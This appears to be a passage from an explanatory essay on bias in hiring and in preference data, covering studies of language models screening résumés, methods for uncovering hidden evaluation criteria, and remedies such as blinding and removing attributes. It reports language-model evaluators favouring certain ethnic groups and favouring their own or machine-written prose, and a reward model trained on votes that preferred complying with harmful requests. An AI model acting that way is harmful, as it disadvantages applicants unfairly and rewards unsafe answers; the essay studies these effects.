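Employers who worry about such effects often delete names from applications. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, studied the details that remain, including the kinds of pastimes that Rivera's interviewers cared about. They had a language model write 100 neutral résumés for real jobs in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies stereotypically associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women. None of the job advertisements asked for a particular language or background.

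Deleting names did little to hide candidates' ethnicity or sex. With all the details present, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 out of 1 for identifying ethnicity and 0.98 for identifying sex on a standard measure of accuracy. It could infer ethnicity from languages and sex from hobbies and activities.

Tan and colleagues then asked 18 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to compare each version with the neutral original. On average, a model's win rates for the best and worst groups differed by 6.5 points. Chinese men had an average rank of 1.3 out of eight, and Indian candidates came last. When the models scored résumés one at a time, Chinese men again did best and Malay women did worst. In this study the models favored the local majority, unlike in Arcuschin and colleagues' tests.

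The models largely agreed on this order, but they were all given the same five sets of details for each group, and the sets differ in more than ethnicity. Four of the five sets for Chinese men include a leadership position such as captain, sergeant or club president, while none of the ten for Malay men and women do. A model that rewarded leadership would therefore favour the Chinese men even if it ignored ethnicity. A smaller test avoided this problem by varying only the stated language. The version associated with Chinese candidates still won most often in all four models tested, though Mandarin may be useful in some jobs that don't require it.

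Asking the models to explain themselves before deciding did not help. The average gap between the best and worst groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points. Nine models improved and nine got worse.

### How much each criterion counts

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, directly estimated how much weight a model gives each of a candidate's attributes. They invented 10,800 freelance software developers by combining attributes in every possible way, and paired each with 16 projects. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated how likely the developer was to be hired in each of the 172,800 pairs, on a ten-point scale. Because each attribute varied independently of the others, its weight is the average change in score when it changes.

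| Difference from a well-matched, experienced man with a European name | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the client asked for | −2.25 |
| No past projects or ratings on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Prefers remote work when the job is on site | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
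| Woman's name | +0.002 |
| Arabic name | +0.001 |

The last two effects are not statistically significant. A simple weighted sum accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, so the model behaved much like the reward functions described at the start. Most of its weights seem sensible, but it gave lower scores to people who charged less than the client was offering. Its explanations described a low rate as a possible sign of inexperience. A client who wanted to save money might reject that criterion.

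Some weights varied with the candidate's name. A man with an Arabic name started 0.026 points lower when everything else matched, but lost 0.071 points less for having too little experience. These differences are tiny compared with the effect of experience itself. However, the model relied more on demographic details when it ranked profiles side by side than when it scored them separately.

The experiment also roughly tested for homophily, because the clients had men's or women's names. If the model had learned that recruiters prefer people like themselves, it might have scored men higher when the client was a man. But the client's apparent sex made no significant difference to how the model evaluated candidates.

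A model that weighs qualifications sensibly may still favour some candidates over others who are equally qualified. Castleman and colleagues created pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better-qualified candidate 96% of the time. But when two candidates had the same qualifications, models often picked one even though they could decline to choose. In software engineering and some other occupations, some models favoured Black and female candidates over equally qualified ones.

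### A preference for one's own prose

A language model can share a writing style with a candidate, though not a school or a sport, and many applicants now use language models to write their applications. A model that favours text like its own resembles the consultants Rivera heard about, who preferred candidates to answer as they themselves would.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether language models prefer their own writing, using 2,245 real résumés written before AI writing tools were common. Models including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote a new opening summary based on the rest of the résumé, then chose between that summary and the applicant's. The researchers define self-preference as the probability that a model chooses its own text minus the probability that it chooses the other, at equal quality. A value of 80% means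 the model chooses its own text 90% of the time. Most of the larger models exceeded 65%, and GPT-4o exceeded 80%.

The machine's summary may have been better written, so Xu and colleagues controlled for quality in two ways. They adjusted statistically for length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé, and they had 18 people judge 30 pairs each without knowing who wrote what. Both controls help, but good writing involves more than the measured features, and 18 people is a small sample.

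Even with a perfect control for quality, a model that prefers its own summary to a person's may be favoring its own style or machine-written prose in general. Comparisons between models help separate the two. DeepSeek-V3 showed a self-preference of 69% against Llama and 28% against GPT-4o, while GPT-4o and Llama had no consistent preference for their own text over other models'. Much of the apparent self-preference in GPT-4o and Llama may therefore be a general preference for machine-written prose. Either preference would disadvantage applicants who write without help. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the evaluator were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

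Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) compared more and newer models in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. Eleven models wrote cover letters for the same 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of them, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the letters from 1 to 10. Developers have released stronger models since, and the researchers expect the results for particular models to change.

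This design lets us estimate a match term. When evaluators also saw the CV, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average for the same candidates. The other evaluators also rated those letters higher, by about 0.09 points, which leaves roughly 0.13 for self-preference. The same subtraction leaves about 0.08 for GPT-5-mini and 0.02 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 may also have favoured its own letters slightly, since it scored them almost exactly at its average while they did worse with the other evaluators than those of any other commercially hosted model.

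Pagan and colleagues held the candidates constant, but they did not control for the quality of the letters or have people rate them. Evaluators rewarded letters that were easy to read and close to the job advertisement. Such letters may be better, so the general ranking of writers could reflect quality. Quality doesn't explain self-preference as easily, because all the evaluators read the same letters.

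Measurable features of the text explained nearly as much of the remaining variation in scores as the writer's identity did (91.0% against 91.1%). It therefore seems more likely that some evaluators favour their own writing because they put extra weight on features common in it than because they recognise it as theirs. Rivera's former athlete did something similar when he treated his own path as the standard of merit.

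Small differences in score can still keep people from getting interviews. In the worst case, the stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of every 25 strong candidates then lost their places because of the writing tool, in addition to the roughly two who would have lost them through ordinary variation in scores.

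### When many employers use similar models

Mary turned down Blake, the squash player, but he still had a chance because Kelly had different preferences, and she picked him. If both women had used the same model, or two models that rank candidates similarly, a rejection by one would have made a rejection by the other more likely.

Using the same ten models, Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten usually chose the rival. If each model's preference were an independent coin toss, about 1% of candidates would be excluded. The actual share was 5.6% with the base models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones.

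After post-training, the models relied more on qualifications, so they agreed more often about who was the better candidate. This probably explains most of the increase. Ten perfect judges choosing between two people would all reject the weaker one, so an exclusion rate of 17.3% is not a measure of unfairness. It does mean that a weaker candidate has fewer chances to find an employer who would judge them differently.

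The differences between groups are more worrying, because the researchers kept each candidate's qualifications the same across every combination of race, sex and age. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of candidates when they appeared to be older and 14.5% when they appeared to be younger. The rate for individual combinations ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%.

All ten models were small enough to run on a single chip, and they judged short structured profiles under the same instructions. Employers write their own prompts and see full applications, which could make their decisions less alike. But they may also buy from the same few suppliers, which would make their decisions more alike.

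## Finding the criteria and putting them to the evaluators

A firm that wants to keep the criteria its interviewers value and drop those they would reject has to find out which properties of a candidate affect the interviewers' choices, and which of those the interviewers think should count. It can find the properties mostly through statistics, without asking for anyone's opinion. But it has to ask the interviewers which ones should count, because their choices don't show whether they approve of what influenced them.

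### Swapping the evaluator

One way to detect a preference for similar people is to vary who does the interviewing. If a firm assigns candidates to interviewers by lot, it can check whether they do better in front of people who resemble them. The analyst fits

log-odds of success = θ·x + γ·m(x, z_j)

where x lists the candidate's features, z_j describes evaluator j, and m(x, z_j) measures how alike the two are. The weights θ apply whoever is judging, and γ is the weight on the match. When an evaluator chooses between two candidates, each term becomes the difference between them.

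The test distinguishes two situations that look identical in a firm's usual records. In the pool where 80% of evaluators are from background A, the candidate from A beats an equally able one from B 64% of the time. The figure would be the same if no evaluator cared about similarity but all of them slightly preferred people from A.

| | Evaluators from A pick the A candidate | Evaluators from B pick the A candidate | θ for background A | γ |
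|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone favours their own group | 73% | 27% | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone favours A | 64% | 64% | 0.57 | 0 |

In the first row, the log-odds are θ + γ = 1 for evaluators from A and θ − γ = −1 for those from B, so θ = 0 and γ = 1. A preference model fitted without data on the evaluators' backgrounds would learn a bonus of 0.57 for A in both cases. Comparing evaluators by background could have shown whether the selectors at St George's favoured people like themselves or shared a wider prejudice.

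Two groups of evaluators are not always enough. Suppose evaluators from A add 1 point for their own group and those from B add 3. The fit gives γ = 2 and θ = −1, the same as if everyone added 2 points for their own group and thought people from B one point better. Evaluators from a third background, who match neither candidate, would help. If they are indifferent between the candidates, A and B probably differ in how strongly they favour their own group.

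The test doesn't work for a single evaluator. Hallam was already a rower at every interview she held, so her choices show only the sum of the credit she gives rowers for rowing and the credit she gives them for resembling her. To separate the two, the analyst needs colleagues who didn't row. γ is therefore an average over a group of evaluators, and Hallam can fairly reply that it may not be true of her.

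The lottery matters because firms seldom match candidates and interviewers at random. For example, partners who rowed may ask to see rowers recommended by old teammates, and those rowers may be better than their files show. Their extra ability would then appear in the fit as favouritism. Under random assignment, as in the Spanish examinations, candidates' ability missing from the files is the same on average whoever judges them. But the lottery doesn't randomise the interviewers' histories. If those who rowed also tend to come from richer families, a positive γ for rowing may reflect a shared class background.

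The test also needs many comparisons when the effect is small. With equally able pairs and equal numbers of evaluators from A and B, about 40 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a match weight of 1 at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a weight of 0.1, roughly what the unhurried film choosers showed, with the same probability takes about 3,100.

We can't tell from γ alone, however precise, why an evaluator favors similar candidates. For the interviewer who passed 9.0% of similar candidates and 4.5% of others, γ would be about 0.74 whether the interviewer had a taste for similar candidates, a false belief about them or better information.

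The analyst's choice of features for x also affects what the test can find. Suppose every interviewer favours rowers and few applicants from poor families have rowed. If x includes rowing, θ absorbs the preference and the analyst may see no penalty for being poor. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose measuring "unjustified" disparities instead. Under their approach, hiring is discriminatory if it favours one group over similarly qualified members of another, whether or not anyone intended this or considered group membership. A firm would then have to decide whether rowing is a qualification, which brings it back to the interviewers' judgement of rowers.

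### Testing the model instead of the interviewer

Once a firm has trained a model on its interviewers' choices, an analyst can test it with pairs of files that differ in one detail, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) argue in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* that algorithms can therefore make discrimination easier to detect, although careless use can also increase it. A developer has to specify what the model predicts, which inputs it uses and which past cases it learns from, and an investigator can examine each of these choices. Human decisions are usually far less specific, since an interviewer can say that she went by her overall impression.

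The same four researchers warn in an earlier working paper, *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (2019), that these benefits "do not happen automatically". They depend on legal requirements that let outsiders examine the whole process. A rejected applicant who can't see the training data or run the model is no better off than one rejected by an interviewer who gives no reasons.

Their argument concerns discrimination in the algorithm's own decisions, and a model is a less reliable guide to the preferences of the people it learned from. A balanced panel of biased interviewers can produce a model that favours neither background. In Agan and colleagues' second film experiment, the rankers favoured the evaluators' own group although the choices showed no reliable gap. A firm that finds a preference for rowers in its model should therefore run a swap test before it tells the interviewers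 that the preference is theirs.

### Finding criteria that nobody listed

Both kinds of test examine only the features the analyst thought of. Hallam might favour a turn of phrase that no one has recorded as a feature. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method that searches a set of choices for criteria without starting from a list. They applied it to seven collections of choices between chatbot answers, after removing questions with a single correct answer.

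The method first converts each answer in a pair into a row of 1,536 numbers and subtracts one row from the other. Readers can't interpret the individual numbers, so the researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the row of differences from a few features. It has 32 features for a whole collection and uses about four for any one pair. Because there are so few, each feature tends to represent a recognisable difference, such as one answer using emojis when the other doesn't. This stage doesn't use the annotators' choices.

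Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer in each pair fits the description better. The researchers discard any feature that doesn't reliably correlate with these judgements, which left about 20 of the 32 on average. The descriptions are rough, with a mean correlation of only 0.33, and Movva and colleagues advise reading examples before trusting a description.

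They bring in the annotators' choices only after the features have been named. For each feature, a logistic regression estimates how much it changes an answer's chance of being chosen when the difference in length is held constant. They control for length because annotators often prefer longer answers, which could make any feature common in long answers look popular.

The criteria differed sharply between collections. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, a collection for training helpful and harmless assistants, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Reddit users liked slang and jokes, which annotators elsewhere marked down. A developer who pooled these collections would mix opposite criteria, much as a firm does when it combines different interviewers'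 judgments.

To measure how much the features capture, Movva and colleagues compared them with a reward model that read the full text. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% for LMArena but 30% for HH-RLHF. If a firm's interviewers reviewed a list like the one for HH-RLHF, they would not see most of what a model could learn from their choices.

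Some annotators had also explained their choices in writing. The method never used these explanations, so Movva and colleagues could check its features against them. In 5,000 comparisons, 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the four features active in that pair, while 33.3% mentioned at least one of four inactive features picked at random. A language model judged the matches and ignored direction, so an explanation that praised a list would match a feature for avoiding lists. The result shows that the features concern things annotators notice. It is weaker evidence that the features caused their choices, because Nisbett and Wilson's readers also gave sensible reasons that had little to do with their ratings.

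The researchers then acted on one of the criteria by reversing the recorded votes in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. In these pairs, typically one answer had declined a harmful request and the other had complied. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe answer in 8.9% of test cases, below the 25% expected from guessing. When trained with those votes reversed, it picked the safe answer in 46.2%, and its scores for other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change reliably.

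This small edit produced a large gain, but Movva and colleagues didn't ask the voters before deciding that their votes were mistaken. Most people would probably agree with that decision about requests for help with a crime, but some voters may have been testing what the chatbots would do and might defend every vote. A developer can have good reasons to overrule voters, but that is different from removing a preference they disavow. A firm that deleted its interviewers' preference for rowers without consulting them would also be overruling them.

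### Criteria that don't vary, and criteria with the wrong name

A search can find a criterion only if the options differ on it. Movva and colleagues call such differences *measurable preferences* and distinguish them from *expressed preferences*, which predict choices. Two of their datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, both instructed annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers differed more in content, because one model wrote four answers reflecting diverse values. Annotators with identical opinions would therefore have appeared to care about different things in the two datasets.

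In hiring, an earlier stage of selection may have removed the variation. If a firm's résumé screen lets through only people who play a sport seriously, the interview records can't show whether interviewers care about sport. To find out, the firm would have to add some candidates who don't, or send interviewers invented files.

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the features a search finds need not be the causes of evaluators' choices. The distinction hardly matters for predicting a model's behaviour, because a model can learn a correlated feature just as well as a causal one, but it matters a great deal when somebody asks the evaluators to judge the feature itself. In Community Alignment, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although about three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples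 suggest that annotators may have objected to unrequested advice rather than to sustainability. One user wanted elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer opened with a lecture on renting clothes or buying them second-hand.

If someone had asked these annotators whether answers should lose for mentioning the environment, many would have said no, but they would presumably have agreed that answers should lose for ignoring the question. A firm could make the same mistake by telling interviewers that they favour rowers when they are responding to an easy, confident tone that the rowers in the pool share. Before asking the interviewers whether they endorse the preference, the firm should have them judge some files in which only the rowing changes and others in which only the tone changes.

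### Principles proposed by a language model

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) derives a list of principles from annotators' judgements. This reverses constitutional AI, in which developers write the list, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers. The researchers show a language model one pair of answers at a time, tell it which one the annotator preferred, and ask for principles that would explain the choice. Software groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the researchers keep the principles that agree with the annotators most often.

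They tested whether the method could recover criteria that the language model would not apply on its own. They took ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers and reversed every choice, so that the worse answer won. When asked to pick the better answer, GPT-4o agreed with these reversed choices 27% of the time. When given a constitution extracted from 65 other reversed comparisons, it agreed 66% of the time.

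The method also found likely biases in real data. In Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, the principle of choosing an overly long answer agreed with about 57% of votes. In another collection, AlpacaEval, the principle of choosing the answer with a numbered list applied to only 12% of the pairs, but agreed with 73% of the judgements on them. Findeis and colleagues caution that several constitutions may fit the same choices equally well, and that none of them shows how the annotators reasoned.

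Movva and colleagues compared their method with inverse constitutional AI on five collections, taking each method's ten strongest criteria from each collection. Of the 50 criteria from their own method, 43 significantly predicted choices after controlling for the others, compared with 28 of the 50 from inverse constitutional AI. The older method also missed the LMArena voters' dislike of refusals. The comparison comes from the newer method's inventors, who add that each method found useful criteria the other missed.

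When criteria are unstated, the source of the proposed criteria may matter more than their number. A language model that proposes reasons for a choice is in much the same position as Nisbett and Wilson's second group, who guessed what would influence a reader without seeing the file. It will tend to suggest things that people regard as reasons. Testing against the data removes the wrong guesses, but it can't add a criterion that nobody would think to offer, such as the position of a pair of stockings on a table. Starting from differences in the text can find such criteria, though the resulting features are harder to name. A firm looking for homophily would do well to try both.

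### Showing people their own decisions

Suppose the firm has a list of criteria and some confidence that they are real. If it tells Hallam "you favour rowers", she may defend herself. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge studied a less direct approach in *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024). As Morewedge explains in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, they ran nine experiments in which people rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings, for example on a driver's skill or on how likely they would be to rent the property. The participants then judged how much biases about race, age or gender, for example, had affected a set of ratings. The researchers presented these ratings either as the participant's own or as those of an algorithm trained on the participant's ratings.

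People saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings, even when the two sets were identical. They were also more likely to correct ratings for bias when they believed an algorithm had made them. Paying participants to report their true beliefs did not remove the difference, so saving face did not fully explain it.

Participants saw as much bias in the algorithm trained on their ratings as in other people's ratings, or in an algorithm trained on other people's. So they were especially lenient towards themselves rather than especially suspicious of machines. Psychologists call this leniency the *bias blind spot*, and the participants most prone to it showed the largest difference between the bias they saw in themselves and the bias they saw in the algorithm.

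The leniency applied to race but not to user reviews. People readily saw that a reasonable criterion had influenced them. In Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*, Morewedge suggests that admitting to a preference for a five-star rental threatens one's self-image less. The firm can use this as a rough clue. If Hallam sees the effect of case marks equally well in her own choices and in the model's, but sees the effect of rowing only in the model's, she probably already thinks rowing should not count.

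It is only a clue, because people can be wrong about the bias they see. When people give different answers about identical ratings, at least one answer is wrong, but the difference alone doesn't show which. It is also easier to correct an algorithm than oneself. Hallam might remove rowing from the model because she thinks it didn't come from her choices. The firm should therefore use the model to draw her attention to the pattern, then show her the same pattern in her own choices and ask again. This requires no deception, because the firm does have a model trained on her choices.

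### Asking about one criterion at a time

Developers can also ask evaluators for their reasons during training rather than afterwards. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) had people choose between two mushrooms, say which colour, shape or smell they preferred, and describe what had mattered. The learner treats anything they left out as irrelevant. It then makes extra training examples by swapping the omitted features between the two mushrooms and keeping the same winner.

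Both simulated users and the 36 real users in a study needed fewer comparisons to teach the system an accurate reward function when they described their reasons than when they only chose. The advantage was larger when fewer features mattered. The people who described their reasons didn't take significantly longer than those who only chose. But the researchers had given them the reward function and taught them to calculate scores with it. The study therefore shows that people can report criteria they knowingly apply, but that isn't the difficulty with Hallam.

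Hallam chose Owen, who rowed, and mentioned only his confidence. Under this assumption, the learner would create a second example in which Samir is the rower and Owen still wins. The two examples cancel out, so the model gets no evidence for favouring rowers. The learner would treat Owen's question about the client the same way if it were on file, because Hallam didn't mention that either. The method therefore enforces the criteria she stated and drops any others that influenced her choice, whether she would reject or defend them.

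A learner can instead choose its questions. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, worked with robot arms that learn tasks from demonstrations, such as carrying coffee past a laptop and a person. Their method identifies features that the teacher handled inconsistently, shows the teacher two movements that differ on those features, and explains what to attend to. In simulations with few questions, it beat standard questioning by up to 30.8%. In a user study, both the choice of questions and the explanations helped.

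Its way of deciding what to ask would miss a steady bias. If Hallam consistently favours rowers, the method would treat rowing as a feature she had taught well. Or the language model that filters out irrelevant features might classify rowing as unrelated to consulting and push its weight towards zero. Either way, nobody would ask Hallam about rowing. The form of the question is still useful. A firm could show her two files that differ only in rowing, tell her that rowing is the point in doubt, and compare her answer with the weight that rowing had in her unprompted choices.

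Wojtowicz and colleagues let people edit the model's conclusions directly. After each of 20 choices, the screen showed three inferences in plain English, such as that the person loved emotionally deep films. Some participants could keep or remove each inference, and others could move it along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". For moral dilemmas, keeping or removing inferences made predictions of other choices 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the same model without the edits, and re-rating them made predictions 2.3 points more accurate. For films, re-rating improved accuracy by 2.6 points, but keeping or removing inferences made no reliable difference.

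The people who had kept or removed inferences about films clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes, by about one point on a six-point scale, even though it predicted their choices no better. The summary may have captured what they would like to watch rather than what they do watch, which is the kind of gap a firm hopes to find, or they may just have liked seeing their own input repeated. An interviewer who approves a tidy account of her own criteria may do so for either reason.

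### Side by side or one at a time

Whether people see options one at a time or side by side can change which criteria they use. In a 2016 study, *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Iris Bohnet, Alexandra van Geen and Max Bazerman asked people to act as employers and choose candidates for an arithmetic or a verbal task. The employers knew each candidate's sex and earlier performance. Those who considered one candidate at a time relied more on stereotypes about which sex was good at the task, while those who saw a man and a woman together relied more on performance. One explanation is that a score is hard to interpret without another to compare it with, so people who see only one candidate fall back on what they believe about the group.

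If an interviewer favours rowers when she sees candidates singly but picks the stronger candidate when she sees two together, the firm has some evidence that she would not defend the preference. But comparing candidates side by side helps only when one is visibly stronger. Hallam had Owen and Samir side by side from the start, and rowing still decided the choice because their marks were equal. The finding also does not automatically apply to machines, since the language model in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment relied more on demographic details when it ranked profiles together.

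### Endorsement or good manners

In most of these procedures, the evaluator can tell that the person asking is interested in bias. When she says that rowing should not count, she may mean it, or she may be saying what a decent colleague would say. Tierney and colleagues suspected that the people who favoured the woman in their experiment may also have been giving the socially acceptable answer.

Payment solves only part of the problem. A researcher can pay an evaluator for correctly estimating how much rowing affected her choices, because the records contain an answer to check against, but they can't confirm whether rowing *should* count. The firm can instead attach a consequence to her verdict. It might tell Hallam, in private, that it will apply her answer to the model that shortlists candidates for her own team. If she secretly wants rowers, saying that rowing shouldn't count would then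 make her less likely to get them. Some people would accept that to protect their reputation, even with a single listener, so her disavowal would be stronger evidence, but not proof, of what she believes.

As another check, the firm could show Hallam a colleague's choices with the same pattern. If she condemns the preference in him but excuses it in herself, she is probably defending herself rather than the criterion. If she excuses it in both, she may well endorse it, and the partners will have to decide whether they endorse it too.

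Survey researchers can estimate how many people are hiding a view without identifying any of them. Half the evaluators receive four harmless statements about hiring and report how many they agree with, but not which. The other half receive the same four and a fifth, "shared interests should count in a candidate's favour". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% agree with the fifth statement. If only 15% say so when asked openly, roughly a quarter of the evaluators were hiding their view. The estimate is imprecise. If people's totals typically vary by about one statement, 120 evaluators give a margin of error of 36 percentage points either way, and reducing that to 10 takes about 1,600 evaluators. The method would suit a survey of a whole industry better than one of a single firm, and it can't show what an individual such as Hallam thinks.

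Evaluators may sincerely want to correct a bias and still not change their choices. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) describes a large experiment in which a company gave its staff a course on bias. Afterwards, they selected women as mentors and as top employees no more often than before. According to a framework by Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke, people correct a bias only if they are aware of it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and can adjust their responses. A course may make people aware of a bias and willing to correct it without teaching them its direction and size or enabling them to adjust their responses.

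A firm that has run a swap test can supply the missing figure. It can tell interviewers that those of them who rowed choose the rower over an equally able finalist 73% of the time, then assign the next season's candidates at random and estimate γ again. If γ doesn't change even though the interviewers knew its size and had time to think, their disavowal deserves less trust. If γ falls only in decisions they expect the firm to review, they were probably being polite.

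## Removing a disavowed criterion and what it costs

Even if Hallam and her colleagues maintain that rowing should not count, and the partners agree, the firm still has ten years of choices that favour rowers and a model that has learned to favour them too. The firm could reverse some of the recorded choices, as Movva and colleagues did with refusals, but it would have to guess which ones depended on rowing. The other remedies change what the model learns from or what it may use after training.

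### Deleting the attribute

Deleting rowing from the files and retraining the model fails to remove the preference for rowers if anything left in the files is correlated with rowing. Suppose half the applicants spent a year abroad before university, and 80% of them rowed, compared with 20% of those who stayed at home. The interviewers add one point for rowing and nothing for the year abroad, so a model that has both features learns weights of 1 and 0.

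Now the firm deletes rowing. Take two equally able candidates, only one of whom went abroad. The chance that the traveller rowed and the other didn't is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The chance of the reverse is 0.04, and in the remaining 0.32 of cases rowing doesn't separate them. The interviewers therefore pick the traveller with probability

0.64 × 0.731 + 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.269 = 0.639

The log-odds are 0.57, and the model now adds 0.57 points for a year abroad, though no interviewer did. Since 80% of rowers went abroad but only 20% of the others did, rowers still score 0.6 × 0.57 = 0.34 points higher on average. The deletion has removed about two-thirds of their advantage, but it has also shifted the rest to the wrong people, because a rower who stayed at home now gets nothing and a traveller who never rowed gets the bonus.

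Real files contain many such traces, and a flexible model can combine them into a better guess. The table shows the same calculation for guesses of different accuracy.

| How often the remaining features correctly reveal whether someone rowed | Rowers' remaining advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 0 |
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.34 |
| 90% | 0.62 |
| 98% | 0.92 |

For sex and ethnicity, the bottom row seems the realistic one, since Gemini inferred both well from the anonymised résumés in Tan and colleagues' study. Models also find traces that nobody would think to delete. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2024) describes neural networks that learned to predict pneumonia from chest X-rays partly by detecting a metal token. Technicians placed the token differently at each hospital, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.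 Amazon's developers had the same difficulty with their recruiting model.

It works better to fit the model with both features in the data and then set the weight on rowing to zero, because the fit assigns the whole preference to rowing and leaves the year abroad at 0. But this requires an accurate record of who rowed. If some rowers leave it off their CVs, the year abroad picks up part of the weight again. The firm also has to be able to find the weight in the model, and a language model that reads whole applications has no single number for rowing.

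Deleting an attribute can even hurt the people the deletion is meant to protect. Hertwig and colleagues explain that women reoffend less often than men with the same criminal history, age and drug use, so a formula that predicts reoffending without considering sex overestimates the risk that women pose. A hiring model that ignored which law school applicants attended would similarly hurt Nicole, the attorney whose school set closed-book exams, because it would treat her marks as equal to marks from open-book exams. Hertwig and colleagues therefore want developers to examine a system's output both with and without the deleted attribute.

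### Hiding it from the evaluator

A firm can also keep the interviewers' preference out of the records by withholding the information it depends on before they choose. In the best-known case, orchestras had musicians audition behind a screen, and the proportion of women they hired rose. American courts likewise usually keep a defendant's criminal record from the people deciding guilt, though it counts heavily in sentencing.

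The screen suits auditions because a jury needs little besides the sound. A consulting firm could black out the hobbies on a CV, but Rivera's interviewers often learned in conversation that they and a candidate both ran marathons. The firm would have to separate the parts of the assessment that don't need a meeting. For example, someone who has never met the candidates could mark their written answers to the case exercise. The marker would not know who rowed, but would also miss anything useful that a candidate had said only aloud.

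Blinded evaluators can use proxies just as models do. A banker who cannot see squash on a résumé may favour candidates from a certain boarding school instead, and the next set of records will then contain a real preference for the school. Blinding also doesn't change the ten years of choices the firm already has. Hertwig and colleagues report three suggested reasons why organisations seldom use it: they assume that people can ignore information that might bias them, they fear that evaluators will lose the use of their experience, and they are slow to change. The fear is more reasonable than the assumption, which is a poor one if Nisbett and Wilson are right about how little people notice of what sways them.

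Hertwig and colleagues propose deciding what to hide from an algorithm by studying what people think a decision should ignore. In their example, survey respondents judged posts containing misinformation. The harm a post might do and the poster's past behaviour affected their decisions, while the poster's politics and number of followers barely did, which suggests hiding politics and follower counts from a moderation algorithm. But this method infers what people want ignored from what they did ignore. It would keep rowing as a criterion in Hallam's case, because rowing plainly affected Hallam's choices. A firm therefore has to ask its evaluators about a criterion as well as measure its effect.

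### Setting the match term to zero

If the firm knows who judged whom, it can fit the same formula as in the swap test and then score new applicants with the match weight γ set to zero. In the pool where 80% of evaluators come from A, this gives equally able candidates from A and B equal scores, whereas the ordinary preference model scored the candidate from A 0.57 higher. It also corrects the ordinary model's underestimate of the weight on ability.

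Setting γ to zero can widen the gap between equally able candidates when the groups differ in how strongly they favour their own. In the 50/50 pool where evaluators from A add 1 point for their own group and those from B add 3, the fit gave γ = 2 and a general weight of −1 on background A. The −1 remains after γ is removed, so the cleaned model scores a candidate from B one point above an equally able one from A, although no evaluator believes that people from B are abler. The gap in the uncleaned model was 0.45. If the firm doesn't want background to count at all, it should set both weights to zero.

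The remedy can't help if all the interviewers rowed, because the firm then has no separate match term to remove. It also can't help if the interviewers differ in tastes that nobody has recorded.

A match term may also contain knowledge. Suppose the Yale degree in ethics, politics and economics is worth half a point more than other degrees. Interviewers who went to Yale add half a point because they know this, and another half because they like meeting people from Yale. Other interviewers add nothing. The fitted model gives the degree a general weight of 0 and a match weight of 1, so setting the match weight to zero discards the knowledge along with the favouritism. The firm would do better to give the degree half a point whoever is judging, but it can't get that figure from the choices. It would need to know how graduates with the degree perform. It also can't assume that the match term contains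 any knowledge, since even the study of Spanish examiners left that question open.

### Outcomes instead of choices

One response to these difficulties is to train the model on how people turned out instead of how evaluators judged them. In medicine, for example, software that looks for knee problems in X-rays usually learns to reproduce clinicians' judgements, and Kleinberg and colleagues cite research showing that clinicians more often miss physical problems in the knees of Black and poorer patients. Training the software on the pain that patients report would avoid copying this error. But outcome data can also be biased, as it was for another medical system that learned from the cost of each patient's care, which its developers used as a measure of illness. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, the system rated Black patients as lower risks,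 even though it had no data on race.

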